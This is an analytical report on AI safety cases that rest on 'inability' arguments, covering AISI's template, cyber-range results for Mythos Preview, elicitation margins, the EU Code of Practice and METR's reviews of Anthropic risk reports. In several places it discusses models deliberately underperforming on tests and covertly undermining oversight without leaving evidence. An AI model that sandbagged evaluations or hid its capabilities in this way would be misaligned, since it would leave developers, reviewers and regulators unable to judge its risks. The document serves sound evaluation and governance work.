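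Neither AISI nor Anthropic presented the April failure on Cooling Tower as a safety case, and AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. Under the template, the failure could have supported only a small part of an inability argument.

The template's main example no longer fit Mythos Preview. AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, which Epoch AI lists as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The template uses nearly the same labels for attackers. Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert tasks 73% of the time, so a developer who used these tasks as proxies could hardly have argued that the model was no help to a novice.

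A narrower claim, that the model couldn't help a technical non-expert attack an industrial control system, might have survived. Narrow claims still matter for strong models. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which accompanied the template itself, AISI expected that safety cases based on safeguards would usually still rely on some claims about inability.

| Claim in the template | What the April result contributes |
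|---|---|
| The model fell short on the proxy task | Good support: the earlier checkpoint never finished the range |
| Evaluators elicited its abilities well enough | Evidence against: it was still making progress when its tokens ran out |
| It wasn't deliberately underperforming | Nothing: a deliberate failure can look like a real one |
| The evaluation settings suit the risk model | Partial support: the model worked alone, without a person's help |
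| The score threshold matches the attacker | Nothing: the result doesn't show how a novice or apprentice would do |
| The proxy task represents the risk model | Little support: the model stalled in ordinary IT |
| The list of risk models is adequate | Nothing: one range covers one scenario |
| The developer could handle novel attacks | Nothing: this depends on monitoring after release |

Cooling Tower resembles an industrial attack much more closely than a capture-the-flag puzzle does. But the model's failure on it didn't show that the industrial risk could be ignored, because an attacker who already had access to the control network would start past the point where the model got stuck.

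The attacker's budget weakens the argument further. AISI's price of about $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6 would let someone with $1,000 make 11 attempts. Epoch AI's count of ten failures leaves an upper limit of 26% on the success rate. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.26)^11 ≈ 96%

if the attempts were independent. Mythos Preview may have cost far more to run. At ten times the price, the attacker could afford only one attempt, with a chance of up to 26%. Neither figure is an estimate of what the model could do, but ten failures can't rule either of them out.

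The best-supported claim in the table was about the earlier checkpoint, so the newer checkpoint's success in May didn't refute it. But a safety case for "Mythos Preview" would have been wrong if it had treated the two checkpoints as one system.

### Safety margins, elicitation and expiry

Goemans and colleagues match elicitation effort to the attacker's sophistication. Limited effort may be enough for a risk model about novices. For sophisticated attackers, evaluators should add tools and scaffolds, train the model on examples, and keep improving the set-up until further work brings diminishing returns. They should also document the process and have it independently reviewed.

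Outsiders may still do better. Some will keep their improvements private, and a state may have a secret collection of software flaws to train a model on. The template recommends setting a "sufficiently conservative" capability threshold, so that a modest improvement after release doesn't make the model dangerous, but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Past elicitation gaps don't suggest how large a safety margin should be. AISI's two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points, while specialised tools raised Qwen3.5's score on live substation equipment by 57 percentage points. A 20-point margin would have covered the first gain but not the second. An evaluator entering a new domain wouldn't know which case was the better guide.

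AISI adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's results approach the threshold. Doubts about the tests, the threshold and deliberate underperformance matter much more when a model is close to the threshold than when it does badly at everything. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the score showing how close the model is. Mythos Preview seemed far from success on Cooling Tower, with zero completions, but a newer checkpoint finished the range only weeks later.

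The template does not solve the problem of completeness. Goemans and colleagues ask how a developer could know that it has identified every relevant risk model, or how many evaluation settings are enough, and call this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge". They assume some of the template's completeness claims without evidence, including the claim that they have identified every important source of under-elicitation.

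They also acknowledge that the template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that future versions could attach probabilities. Some invented numbers show why this might change a reader's impression. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the list of risk models is adequate, a 70% chance that the proxy tasks are representative, and an 80% chance that the elicitation was good enough. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is

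0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 50%

This is the chance that the argument works. The model could be safe even if the argument fails. Still, a reader who saw three supported claims might have guessed well over 50%.

Under the template, a developer would attach a procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change, rather than a fixed expiry date. The developer could also watch public leaderboards for new ways of improving similar models. Revision is less useful for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back. Goemans and colleagues therefore think such a model may need a more future-proof case. For example, a case based on Qwen3.5's score with ordinary tools would have failed once somebody built better tools, but the model would have stayed in circulation.

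Developers can also state in advance which later models an argument covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic argued its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Reviewers can check a new model against such a scope, although somebody still has to measure whether the model falls inside it.

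### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also has a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers may show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules underlying the Code took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, with the Commission due to begin enforcing them a year later.

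The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's requirements on elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Suitable measures include changing the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and training the model further.

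This appears stricter than the template, which accepts limited elicitation when the attacker is a novice. In a neglected domain, though, even the best available elicitation methods may be poor, so a developer could use them and still badly underestimate a model. The requirement to match likely misusers offers more protection, provided the developer considers what those people could build.

The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code's signatories commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. Their risk modelling should inform the design of their evaluations, and monitoring after release should feed back into the analysis. For an untested domain, a likelihood estimate has to depend on an assumption about how capability transfers from tested domains, because the developer has no measured success rate.

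Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exemptions. The first applies if a developer shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. That is an inference from tested domains to untested ones, and two models with equal scores on mainstream software could differ on industrial equipment. The second applies if a developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Few people can build industrial tests, so qualified evaluators may be hardest to find for the domains with the least evidence.

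### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer uses claims that a model lacks a capability in practice. It assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. It covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat people using the models for cyberattacks as a separate threat, so it provides no direct evidence about industrial hacking.

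Anthropic's first claim in the section on misalignment is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably couldn't deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims depend on this one, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed misconduct as a sign that little misconduct occurs.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave this reason more weight than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

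These two judgements are compatible, because a misaligned model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Roughly,

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable enough, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

Suppose a reviewer can't rule out misalignment and doesn't want to rely on the safeguards, and so assumes a 100% chance that the model is misaligned and a 100% chance that the safeguards fail. If there is a 1% chance that the model is capable enough to cause the harm, the risk is at most 1%. If a stronger model raises that chance to 20%, the limit rises to 20%, even if its alignment and safeguards are no worse. These numbers are invented, but they show why a conclusion that depends mainly on limited capability can quickly become outdated.

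The evidence for limited capability was not very deep. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Before Mythos 5's release in June, METR (2026) separately tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. METR couldn't set a limit because the model did too well, solving some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before.

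METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. Its results also fit the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for the same conclusion. This evidence reasonably supports "probably could not", but it is much weaker than a clear failure on a test would be. METR wanted harder tasks, more time and more information from the developer.

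In October, METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This makes a reassuring result weaker evidence of low risk, just as a model's failure on an industrial test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability if capable models would fail too. Anthropic itself lists related limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

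In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found problems that closely parallel both of the template's weak points. METR thought the argument omitted a risk model in which AI could cause harm by greatly accelerating AI research before automating it completely.

Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey as a proxy for the model's real ability. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, treating missing data as evidence of inability.

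METR accepted the conclusion anyway, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied instead on later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A lack of reports is stronger evidence here than it is for firmware flaws, because automating a whole field of research would be hard to hide.

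METR got much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A model can cross that threshold and still be too weak to cause a catastrophe, but the next model has less room to improve before the inability argument fails.
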